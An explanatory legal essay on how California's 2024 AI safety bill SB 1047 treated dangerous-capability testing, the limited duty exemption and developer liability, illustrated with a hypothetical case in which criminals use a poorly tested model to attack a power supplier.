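# When passing its own safety tests does not protect an AI developer from liability

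## Capability tests, negligence and the California bill of 2024

Companies that train large AI models commonly test them for dangerous abilities before release, and use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If the tests miss a dangerous ability and the model then helps to cause serious harm, a court or regulator has to decide whether the company is responsible. Negligence law provides a general rule for this, and for a few months in 2024 a bill in the California legislature contained a much more specific one.

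In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a language model and spends three weeks testing whether it can help an attacker break into computer networks. The testers ask it about known software flaws and set it a series of practice break-ins, most of which it fails. They conclude that the model has no dangerous ability in this area, and the company starts selling access. Seven months later, a criminal group connects the model to ordinary hacking tools, which the testers never did, and shuts down a regional power supplier's control systems, causing $600 million in damage. Before the release, a rival developer had reported publicly that its own similar model got much better at break-ins once it had those tools.

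The company's defence is that it tested and found nothing. The power supplier replies that the test was poor, and that anyone who followed the field could have known why. The dispute is hard to resolve because nobody in the story lied or acted in bad faith.

### What a capability test is

A capability test evaluates what a model can do, rather than what it usually does in ordinary use. The tests relevant here measure how much a model could help someone cause severe harm. Some are exams with graded questions on virology or software flaws. In others, testers give the model a practice network and count how many machines it breaks into. The most expensive kind gives two groups of people the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compares how far each group gets.

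That last design comes closest to measuring what the California drafters wanted to know. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text of Senate Bill 1047 as introduced, defined "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. The harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of similar severity. The definition therefore compares what someone could do with the model to what they could do without it. An exam score alone doesn't measure that difference, because a model that recites textbook facts about toxins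 may add nothing to what a library offers, while one with a mediocre score could still save an attacker months of work.

A company needs a threshold, preferably set before it sees the scores, to turn a test result into a release decision. If the model stays below the threshold, the company releases it with ordinary precautions. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, restricts access to selected customers or holds the model back.

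The weak step is the inference from "our testers did not get the model to do this" to "the model cannot do this". If a model breaks into the practice network, that is solid evidence that it can break into networks of that kind. A failure depends on both the model's ability and the testers' effort, which are difficult to separate. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training used to draw out a model's full ability. Inadequate elicitation can produce a false negative, in which the test misses a capability the model has. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended the bill, conceded that the capabilities of the most advanced language models are hard to elicit fully and that good practice for doing so was still developing.

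A model can also change after the test. The bill called this "posttraining modification", which included additional training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Under the bill, a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. By that standard, the tests in the invented case were too narrow, because they did not cover the model's use with tools, which is how the criminals used it.

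### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Negligence is part of tort law, the civil law that lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from those responsible. California's basic negligence rule is section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024) listed as existing law. It makes people responsible for injuries they cause to others by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

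A claimant has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of reasonable care, which means the conduct of a careful person in the same circumstances.
- Causation: the shortfall brought about the harm, and the link between them is close enough for the law to recognise.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

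The power supplier could easily prove damage. Most of the argument would be about breach, with the company citing its three weeks of testing as evidence of care and the supplier citing the missing tools as evidence that the care was not enough. Causation is harder to prove than it looks, because the supplier would have to show that a better test would have made a difference, for instance by leading the company to see the danger and delay the release. The company would also point out that criminals carried out the attack, and it could dispute whether it owed any duty to a stranger whom somebody else chose to attack.

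A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, even if the defendant did not. A company's failure to think about hacking tools does not by itself make the risk unforeseeable.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so the quality of the company's tests would mostly be irrelevant. A safe harbour, by contrast, is a legal rule that protects a party that has taken specified steps. If the safe harbour were broad enough, a company could end the lawsuit by showing that it ran the required tests.

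SB 1047 contained something like a narrow safe harbour. A developer that found its model free of hazardous capabilities escaped most of the duties in the bill. But under a provision near the end of the introduced text, the new duties applied in addition to any others and relieved nobody of obligations under other law. The power supplier could therefore have sued for negligence regardless of what the developer had certified to the state.

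The drafters seem to have expected such lawsuits. They assigned a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to propose model jury instructions for cases brought by people injured by a hazardous capability. The office had to consider, among other things, the extent and quality of the developer's capability testing and how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. By June the drafters had narrowed the instructions to violations of the bill itself and allowed California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to decline to adopt them.

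### The bill from February to September 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, which in California means that they were outside groups working for its passage. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill together with a coalition of industry associations.

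The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models that developers could expect to perform about as well. A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability could make a "positive safety determination", which exempted it from most of the duties unless the determination was unreasonable. Section 22603(h)(3), the identified-risk clause, set part of the test for unreasonableness by treating a risk, or a weakness in testing, as foreseeable once another developer of a comparable model or certain official and expert bodies had identified it. The state Attorney General could sue over violations and seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

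On 16 April Wiener amended the bill and renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate, since it described a legal effect and no longer sounded like a certificate of safety. In a smaller edit, the February wording that a developer "shall" determine before training whether its model qualified became "may" in the California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024. To qualify, a developer still had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

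The standard changed only after the bill reached the other chamber, the Assembly. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported at the time that Wiener made this and other changes in response to industry groups. The same amendments limited the bill to models whose training computation cost more than $100 million and no longer covered other models that merely performed as well. They also delayed enforcement, barring courts from awarding damages for violations before July 2025 or civil penalties for violations before 2026.

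How much the new standard relaxed the requirement is debatable. To exclude the possibility that a model is dangerous, a developer has to address every way it might be dangerous, and failing to find a danger in testing is weak evidence that none exists. Assurance is a matter of degree, and the June text added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This did little to reassure opponents, and the Brookings commentary describes a letter, written after that sentence was added, in which researchers at Caltech called the required degree of confidence virtually impossible.

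On 18 June the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, subject to amendments that included "eliminating the limited duty exemption", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2024). The amended text of 20 June required every developer of a covered model to assess it before use or release and put reasonable safeguards in place, whatever its tests showed. The amendments also removed the identified-risk clause, which had been in the bill for a little over four months, because it existed only to define when reliance on the exemption was unreasonable.

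Further amendments over the summer required developers to take reasonable care instead of providing reasonable assurance. They also allowed the Attorney General to sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, as Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, had requested. Brookings called this limit the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill's protective power. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave its final approval 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

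Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message objected that it picked out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. These objections concern the bill's scope and have no bearing on the identified-risk clause, which had been removed three months earlier. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the privacy committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill on the subject, recounts that Newsom then convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating the most advanced models.

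### Why the clause is still worth reading

The identified-risk clause never bound anyone. No developer claimed the exemption that it qualified, and no court had occasion to interpret it.

The problem the bill addressed exists even without it. Brookings noted that AI developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary tort law. In a case like the power supplier's, a jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have seen the gap in its tests, and negligence law provides fairly little guidance on how to decide. Testing methods for AI models are new, customs among developers are still forming, and opposing experts could testify that the omission was obvious or that nobody could have thought of it.

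The California drafters replaced part of that dispute with a question closer to a matter of record. Under their clause, the supplier would have needed the rival's account, the date of the release, and an argument that the two models were comparable and that the weakness applied to both, rather than proof of what a careful tester would have imagined. This is much easier to prove, but much harsher on a developer that missed the account or read it and reasonably disagreed. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on drafting details, such as how similar a "comparable" model has to be and what counts as having "identified" a weakness. A legislature or court that wants to tie a developer's responsibility to what others in the field already know will have to settle the same details, as the spring 2024 texts tried to do.

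## How a developer declared a model free of dangerous capabilities

Under section 22603 of SB 1047, a developer could claim the exemption before training, by comparing the planned model with an existing one, or after training, by relying on capability tests. In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, subdivision (a) contained the comparison, subdivision (b) listed what a developer without an exemption had to do before and during training, and subdivision (c) contained the tests.

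### Comparison before training

A developer claiming the exemption before its model existed could not test the model, so it had to compare the planned model with an existing one. The developer had to conclude that the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and would have no greater general capability. The existing model could be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or any model that already had an exemption.

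The relevant benchmarks were those commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models. The drafters did not name them, and in April the California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who was supposed to decide which ones qualified. The June amendments made the problem worse by deleting the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, while the exemption still referred to the benchmarks in that definition. Developers would have had to wait for the Frontier Model Division's guidance, due by July 2026.

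General benchmarks are also a poor guide to specific dangers. They were the only criterion in the California Legislature's February text, and by mid-April the drafters had added the condition about general capability. That addition helps when benchmark scores understate a model's overall ability, but not when a model is mediocre at most things because its developer trained it mainly to break into networks.

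The developer also had to forecast this comparison. Wiener told the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance is predictable from the computing power used to train it, but that its performance on any individual task is less predictable. The exemption depended on individual performance on every relevant benchmark. A planned model that was clearly weaker overall would still not qualify if its developer expected it to score slightly higher on one of them.

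At first, hardly any developer could have used this route. The largest models of early 2024 had taken about 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the bill's threshold, so there was no exempt covered model to compare against. Developers could have used only smaller models for the comparison, and they rarely spend more than 10^26 operations on a model weaker than a small one, except perhaps when training on a narrow body of scientific data. The Senate committee thought that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. The comparison would have become useful later, once a leading company had tested its model and claimed an exemption, because companies with weaker models could then have relied on that result without repeating the work.

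### Tests after training

A developer without an exemption could still train its model, but it first had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run after training and the results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, so the developer had to choose its pass mark before it had any scores. It could revise the protocol later, but it had to send the new version to the state within ten business days, so a lowered pass mark would have left a record.

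The protocol also had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with:

- fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts who were trying to demonstrate the dangerous ability;
- the possibility of post-training modifications generally;
- a reasonable margin for safety, because a model that came close to a hazardous capability did not qualify;
- the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or to create another covered model, in a way that produced hazardous capabilities (an addition of 16 April).

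Finally, the description had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests.

The bill's demand for outside experts was probably the hardest to meet. It called for people who would try to make the model behave dangerously, whereas a company's own testers may be relieved to find nothing.

The list did not specify how many attempts testers should make, how much they should spend, or how large a margin was reasonable. The definition of a hazardous capability was also a problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee that testers would find the definition's $500 million damage threshold extremely hard to assess. If a model takes over nine of the twenty machines in a practice network, someone still has to estimate from that result how much money would be lost in a real attack.

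### Certification under penalty of perjury

The developer itself determined that a model qualified for the exemption, then certified this to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. No official had to approve it. A certificate filed before training had to give the basis for the determination. One filed after training also had to include the specific methodology and results of the tests. The developer had to file the post-training certificate within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after it put the model into commercial, public or widespread use. The state might therefore have first seen the test results a month after release.

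The perjury provision alarmed the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce considered the required certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (CalChamber, 2024). The trade group Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison. It also quoted Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who imagined a skilled hacker with poor English. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email, which he uses to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball thought the chatbot's developer might then face a perjury investigation.

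That seems unlikely. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, and the certificate was an account of the developer's reasons and tests. A developer that described them honestly would not have committed perjury, even if its conclusion was wrong. The hacker in Ball's example also gets very little help from the model, probably too little to count as a hazardous capability. Brookings later said that opponents of the bill had misrepresented several points, including the meaning of perjury.

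### What the exemption removed

The benefit depended on when the developer claimed the exemption. The table shows which of the main duties applied under the April text.

| Duty | Exempt before training | Exempt after tests | Never exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures, shutdown capability and safety protocol during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability tests after training | No | Yes | Yes |
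| Safeguards against misuse before release | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly certification by a senior officer | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of certain safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An exemption also freed a developer from the rule against releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause mass casualties or comparable harm.

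The exemption was most useful to developers that wanted to publish their models for anyone to download and modify. CalChamber objected that the shutdown requirement and responsibility for what others did with a model would impede open-source releases. An exempt developer did not have to provide a shutdown capability or safeguards against misuse.

The developer of an exempt model still had to re-evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards periodically and report some incidents, including unauthorised use of a hazardous capability. It did not have to report theft of the model. The California Assembly's privacy committee slightly overstated the exemption when it wrote in June that an exempt model was free of all the bill's downstream requirements.

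### How one mistake could spread

Because any exempt model could serve as a reference, a developer could use one exemption to justify another. Suppose the company in the power supplier's case claims an exemption for its model, A, after three weeks of tests without hacking tools. A second developer then claims an exemption for model B before training it, because it expects B to be weaker than A on every benchmark. A third developer claims one for its planned model C by comparing it with B. All three models are exempt, although testers have examined only A.

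The comparisons show at most that C is no more capable than B, and that B is no more capable than A. If A can in fact break into a power supplier's network, they do little to show that B and C are safe. B and C may be too weak to do the same damage, but their developers didn't have to check, because only models without an exemption had to be tested after training.

Suppose, for illustration, that all three models have the dangerous ability and that a test misses it one time in ten. If each developer runs its own independent test, all three models escape detection one time in a thousand, compared with one time in ten if B and C rely on A's test. The average number of mistaken exemptions is 0.3 either way, but comparison makes the mistakes happen together. It also removes two further tests that, when A's test misses the ability, would have a 99 percent chance of finding it between them. The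 real difference would be smaller, since developers copy each other's methods and tend to miss the same things.

The chain can also fail even if A is harmless. If B's developer trained it mainly on network intrusion, B could be worse than A on every general benchmark but much better at breaking into networks.

Section 22603 had no rule for what happened to B and C once the mistake about A came to light. They might have lost their exemptions along with A, or kept them until somebody showed that each exemption was unreasonable in its own right. Under an amendment in the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Presumably, this was meant to keep a new model from counting as dangerous for offering help that exempt models already gave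 everyone. But whether a model qualified for an exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, so the definitions were circular. With A wrongly exempt and on the market, the developer of a fourth model could have argued that its model's break-in skills added nothing new, and the best reply would have been that A had never qualified.

### "Reasonably exclude the possibility" and "reasonable assurance"

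The June change from exclusion to assurance matters most when tests find nothing. Suppose testers have a model attempt the same break-in 300 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts would still fail all 300 about one time in twenty, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts. It is hard to claim that the tests even "reasonably" exclude the possibility of such a model. Whether they provide reasonable assurance depends on how much doubt the law allows. The June definition did not require full or practical certainty, but it did not specify how much less would be enough.

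The California Legislature's February text already required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent the worst harms. Until the June amendment extended this weaker standard to exemptions, a developer needed stronger evidence to escape the bill's duties than to comply with them. That made sense because, if the tests were wrong, a developer that had kept its safeguards could still limit the harm, while an exempt developer might have no safeguards.

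The new standard required only "reasonable assurance", and claiming the exemption was optional, but some opponents described the standard as absolute. Chamber of Progress left out both points when it said that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one.

### The objection that a developer cannot test before training

The California Chamber of Commerce's main argument against the exemption was that developers have to train a model to test it, but the bill would not let them train it until they had determined that it was safe. The Chamber's coalition wrote that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all. Chamber of Progress (2024) made a similar complaint in its April letter, saying that developers would have to guard, before training a model, against what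 third parties might do with it.

The Chamber was right that a developer cannot test an untrained model, but wrong that a developer needed an exemption to train one, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in April. Even the bill's early versions only required a developer to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it had to put the protections in place and could then train the model. Two weeks later Wiener's amendments made even that inquiry optional, but the Chamber repeated its argument with updated terminology.

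The objection applies to neither route to the exemption. The comparison did not involve testing the planned model, and the capability tests took place after training. The Chamber could have made a better argument from subdivision (b), which barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The protocol also had to provide reasonable assurance before training. Those conditions could have stopped a training run, and a developer had to meet them without a finished model to examine. But it could meet them by relying on its safeguards, so they were still far from a ban.

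The California Assembly's privacy committee nevertheless accepted the Chamber's point in June and made it the first of two reasons for abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the catch-22 passage in support. In its explanation, it did not mention the second chance after training, which was in the text it was amending.

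The committee's other reason was that the bill assumed that advanced models above a certain amount of computing power were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether. This argument is more serious, but Wiener had told the Senate that the threshold was the point at which developers should begin testing, because without tests nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. On that view, once a model passes good tests, the state has the information it wanted. The Assembly committee conceded that models at the threshold "may end up being completely harmless". Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027, so a regulator would decide which models were too weak to matter, instead of developers deciding through their own tests.

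Under the committee's replacement text, developers still had to name their tests in advance, describe them in enough detail for others to replicate, and explain how they assessed the risks of post-training modifications. But the text dropped the exemption, along with the requirements to leave a margin for safety and to have outside experts try to demonstrate a dangerous ability. From 2028, a developer would instead have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing its model.

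## When that declaration was unreasonable

A developer could drop most of its safeguards based on its own tests, but only if its determination was reasonable. In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, section 22603(h)(1) provided that relying on an unreasonable exemption "does not relieve a developer of its obligations under this section". Paragraph (2) made an exemption unreasonable if the developer "does not take into account" reasonably foreseeable dangers or flaws in its tests that "lead to an inaccurate determination".

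To use paragraph (2) against a developer, the state would have had to show that:

- there was a risk of harm, or a weakness in the tests;
- it was reasonably foreseeable, for instance because another developer had already identified it;
- the developer did not take it into account;
- as a result, the determination was inaccurate.

### What "does not relieve" meant

Under subdivision (h), a developer that made an unreasonable determination lost its excuse for not carrying out its other duties, though the determination was not itself a violation. Those duties had applied all along, so a developer that released its model without safeguards in March would have been in violation since March, even if nobody noticed the mistake until October.

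The state therefore also had to show that the developer had neglected one of those duties. A developer that claimed the exemption but kept its security measures and safeguards would have faced little liability, perhaps only for missing the yearly certification. The risk would have been much greater for a developer that had published its model for anyone to download, because it could not add safeguards to copies on other people's computers.

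Paragraph (2) also began with "is unreasonable if", not "only if", so a declaration may have been unreasonable in other ways. For example, a developer might declare a model harmless after it breaks into eighteen of twenty practice machines. The tests worked and the developer overlooked no risk, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the results. The developer would probably have lost the exemption anyway, because it did not meet the basic standard for claiming one, but paragraph (2) gave the state something more specific to prove.

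### A risk the developer considered and dismissed

In the power supplier's case, the company tested its model without hacking tools, although a rival had reported that such tools made a similar model much better at break-ins. Suppose the company's testers had read that report but skipped tests with the tools, writing in a memo that tools wouldn't help their model because it loses track of its plan after a few steps. If they were wrong, did the company take the weakness into account?

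In the ordinary sense of the words, it did. The drafters also used stronger verbs elsewhere in section 22603. A developer claiming the exemption before training had to "incorporate" applicable guidance, and a developer without an exemption had to "implement" it. Courts often presume that a legislature meant different things by different words, and the company's lawyers would say that taking something into account is less demanding than acting on it.

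This reading would let any developer protect itself with a sentence in a file. It also fits badly with the word "unreasonable", since people can consider a risk and still dismiss it for terrible reasons. A court would probably have looked for genuine consideration of the risk without requiring the right answer. A memo would then have helped the company a good deal if it was backed by a day of trial runs with tools, but very little if it contained only a bare assertion.

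Even a good memo might not have protected the company. A developer without an exemption had to implement guidance that included industry best practices, among them "testing procedures undertaken by developers of comparable models". If the rival's tests with hacking tools counted as such a practice, the company had to adopt them until it obtained its exemption, even if it thought they were not useful.

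In April, California's Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but that the bill used the word "reasonable" in so many definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret them. A single determination could involve a reasonable exclusion, a reasonable margin for safety and a reasonably foreseeable risk. Wiener promised to keep working on the balance, but the wording of the test for unreasonableness was the same in June.

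### A careless determination that happened to be right

Two companies run the same poor tests, and both ignore the same published warning. One model turns out to be dangerous and the other harmless. Under paragraph (2), only the company with the dangerous model loses its exemption, because only its determination was inaccurate.

This is somewhat arbitrary, although negligence law has a similar feature, since a careless driver who hits nobody owes no compensation. The bill required an inaccurate determination rather than an injury, so the state could in principle have acted against the first company before any criminal used its model. But it would have needed evidence that the model was dangerous, and getting that evidence would usually have meant running the test the company had left out. The bill did not assign the Frontier Model Division the task of testing models.

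Because of the margin for safety, a developer could also be wrong to declare a model exempt even if the model fell short of a hazardous capability. For example, a model that made it much easier to cause $450 million of damage to power grids would not have reached the $500 million threshold, but it would have been too close to that threshold to be exempt.

The drafters probably meant that a determination was inaccurate only if the developer was wrong about the model. A lawyer for the state might have argued that the lucky company's determination was inaccurate even though its model was harmless. By definition, the exemption depended on what the developer could reasonably exclude, and a company with poor tests couldn't reasonably exclude much, so it claimed a justified confidence that it did not have. But on that reading, ignoring a foreseeable weakness would nearly always have made the determination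 inaccurate, and the words "that lead to an inaccurate determination" would have added almost nothing.

The words about inaccuracy probably applied to both foreseeable risks of harm and testing weaknesses, because subdivision (h) paired risks and weaknesses throughout, and it's hard to see why carelessness about one would be treated more harshly than carelessness about the other. Grammatically, though, the words could also apply only to testing weaknesses, which they directly followed. On that reading, a developer that ignored a foreseeable risk of harm would have acted unreasonably even if its model was safe.

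Subdivision (c), however, separately required a developer without an exemption to carry out testing "sufficient to determine" whether its model qualified. The lucky company's three weeks of inadequate tests might have violated that duty whatever the model could do, even though the accuracy requirement protected the company's exemption.

### Honest mistakes reported within 30 days

The California Legislature's February text made no allowance for developers that honestly but wrongly determined, before training, that they were exempt. By the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April, Wiener had added a rule on good-faith errors. A developer that made such an error counted as compliant if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had put in place the protections required of developers without an exemption.

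The committee described this rule and then noted that another part of the bill denied protection to unreasonable determinations. It did not explain which rule applied to a developer that was honest but careless. The amendments of 16 April settled this by adding to subdivision (h) that a determination resulting from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer reported it under the rule. An honest developer could therefore overlook a published warning and keep its protection, as long as it discovered the mistake quickly and shut the model down.

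The rule made most sense when a developer's forecast turned out to be wrong. Suppose a developer expects its planned model to score lower than an exempt model on every relevant benchmark, so it claims the exemption before training. It finishes training on 2 February, runs the benchmarks ten days later and finds that the new model is better at programming than the exempt one, which means it never qualified. The developer has until 4 March to report this, and it has to keep the model switched off while it writes a safety protocol and improves its security.

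The rule would have been much less useful when a developer had missed a danger. A developer with an exemption from before training did not have to test the finished model, so it might have had no reason to look for dangerous abilities during those 30 days. If it discovered one on the fortieth day, it would have lost the guaranteed protection and would have had to argue successfully that its original determination was reasonable.

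The rule's wording also excluded determinations made after training. A developer that reported its error was deemed to be in compliance with "this subdivision", meaning subdivision (a), which dealt only with exemptions claimed before training. The new sentence in subdivision (h) referred back to reports under the same subdivision. A developer that relied on capability tests under subdivision (c) had no equivalent protection, even if it made an honest mistake and reported it quickly.

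The drafters may have thought that developers with a finished model deserved less leniency. Or they may not have noticed, since the 30-day period would have worked badly for tests. A developer that spent three weeks testing would have had nine days left to discover that the tests were wrong.

The bill also did not say what a developer had to do if it discovered such a mistake later. The developer could hardly have kept relying on the exemption, because a developer that knows its model is dangerous can no longer reasonably rule that out. But the bill gave no assurance that reporting the mistake and stopping would protect the developer from penalties for the months before.

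### What the state could do

A developer that lost its exemption and had neglected its duties faced a civil lawsuit by the state Attorney General. Until 16 April, the bill required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. The new text instead allowed a lawsuit after a finding of a violation by the Attorney General, who could therefore ignore small failures such as a missed form.

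A court could then have ordered several remedies:

- an injunction or similar order, which could include deleting the model;
- damages for people who had suffered from the violation, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant over and above compensating its victims;
- a full shutdown of the model;
- a civil penalty.

The bill allowed injunctions and deletion orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties had no such condition, so a developer could have had to pay one before its model hurt anybody. That changed in August, after the exemption was removed. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on a website supporting the bill, listed among the changes a limit on civil penalties for harmless violations.

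In April, the maximum penalty was still a share of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour: 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. That would have led to arguments over which expenses counted, such as failed experiments or data also used for other models. The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced development cost with the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices for cloud computing. A company that trained on its own chips could no longer reduce its maximum penalty by showing it had paid less than the market price.

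The new figure was easier to calculate, but two weeks after the change, the California Assembly's privacy committee still described the penalties as percentages of non-labour development cost.

The June text would also have barred courts from ordering a developer to delete its model for violations before 2026, and would have allowed them to order a full shutdown for those violations only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety.

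### The power supplier's case in court

Suppose that the June text had become law. With dates added, the power supplier's case might have gone as follows.

- **15 January 2026:** The rival publicly reports that hacking tools made its model much better at break-ins.
- **2 February:** The company finishes training its own model, using computing power worth $200 million at average cloud prices.
- **3 to 23 February:** Its testers set the model practice break-ins without hacking tools. The model fails most of them, and the company concludes that it qualifies for the exemption.
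- **2 March:** The company starts selling access, without safeguards against misuse.
- **27 March:** It certifies the exemption to the Frontier Model Division and describes its tests, five days before the deadline.
- **2 October:** Criminals connect the model to hacking tools and shut down the power supplier's control systems, causing $600 million in damage.
- **14 December:** The Attorney General sues.

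The Attorney General first examines the model, because the size of the loss doesn't prove that the company's determination was inaccurate. The criminals had their own hacking tools and might have succeeded without the model. To test this, the state's experts give several teams a copy of a power supplier's network. In a week, teams with only the hacking tools take control of two of its twenty machines, while teams that also have the model take control of thirteen. This is good evidence that the model made such attacks significantly easier, though the company can still dispute how closely the copy resembled the real network.

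Next, the experts repeat the company's February tests, which they can do because the certificate included the methodology. The only change is that they give the model access to hacking tools, and it now succeeds at most of the break-ins. This connects the company's wrong conclusion to its decision to test without tools. If the model had still failed at the break-ins, the company could have said that testing with tools would have led it to the same conclusion.

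Foreseeability is easier to prove. The rival published its report more than six weeks before the release, and the Attorney General argues that the two models were comparable. The company's test plan, emails and certificate don't mention hacking tools, so it has no evidence that it took the problem into account. The court believes the managers' claim that they acted in good faith, but the rule on good-faith errors does not apply because the company made its determination after training. Even if the rule did apply, the company would have been too late, since the 30 days ended on 4 March.

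The exemption therefore gives the company no protection. The Attorney General still has to identify a duty that the company neglected, and the obvious one is the duty to put reasonable safeguards in place before release. The company might reply that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped a determined criminal group, but it would have trouble persuading the court because it installed none.

The maximum penalty for a first violation is 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million. The Attorney General asks for more because the company also failed to file a yearly certification, which in this example was due on 1 September. If that counts as a later violation, it could add as much as 30 percent, or $60 million, for a total of $80 million. The bill didn't define a separate violation or say whether a developer had to lose one case before it could commit a "subsequent" violation. The company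 would argue that both failures resulted from one mistake.

Under the April text, the maximum penalty would have depended on the company's other expenses. If data, equipment and earlier experiments had brought its non-labour costs to $300 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $30 million.

None of this would have compensated the power supplier. A $20 million penalty is about 3 percent of the supplier's loss. The court could have awarded the supplier damages in the Attorney General's case, and the supplier could also have sued for negligence itself. Damages would have been a much larger threat to the company than the penalty.

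### Weil's objection that reasonable mistakes went unpunished

If the rival had published its report on 16 March, two weeks after the release, the company's determination would still have been wrong, but unless a court found the weakness foreseeable for some other reason, it would probably have been reasonable. The company would then have kept its exemption and paid no penalty under the bill, even though its model, its tests and the damage would have been the same.

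The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the bill and its focus on the most dangerous models but objected to this result. Under the exemption, a developer would not be in violation if it relied in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken conclusion. Weil thought this put too much weight on judging whether developers' conclusions were reasonable. He wanted a form of strict liability, in which developers would pay for the harm their models caused even if nobody could prove that the dangerous ability was foreseeable.

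Weil read the bill correctly. Subdivision (h) did not expressly protect reasonable mistakes, but denying protection to unreasonable determinations would have had little point if reasonable ones had none either. The exemption also depended on what a developer could reasonably conclude, so a developer could qualify even if its conclusion was wrong.

The objection is most persuasive for the developer with the most capable model. Other developers can learn from what others have already found, and the state can hold them to it. The leader may be the first to build a model with a particular dangerous ability, before anyone has discovered how to test for it, so the rule was most lenient where the uncertainty was greatest. Weil similarly thought it would be extremely hard to call the bill's safeguards inadequate if no one had yet thought of better ones.

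The power supplier could have sued for negligence anyway, but Weil wanted to give developers a new incentive to find dangers that nobody had identified. A developer that expects to pay for every disaster has a reason to keep looking after it has dealt with the known problems, and the exemption weakened that reason.

Weil also criticised tying the penalties to a model's training cost, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. In the power supplier's case, the maximum first penalty would have been $100 million instead of $20 million if the model had taken $1 billion of computing power to train, even for an identical attack. Weil acknowledged that training costs are easy to calculate, but he would have preferred a rougher measure of the risk itself.

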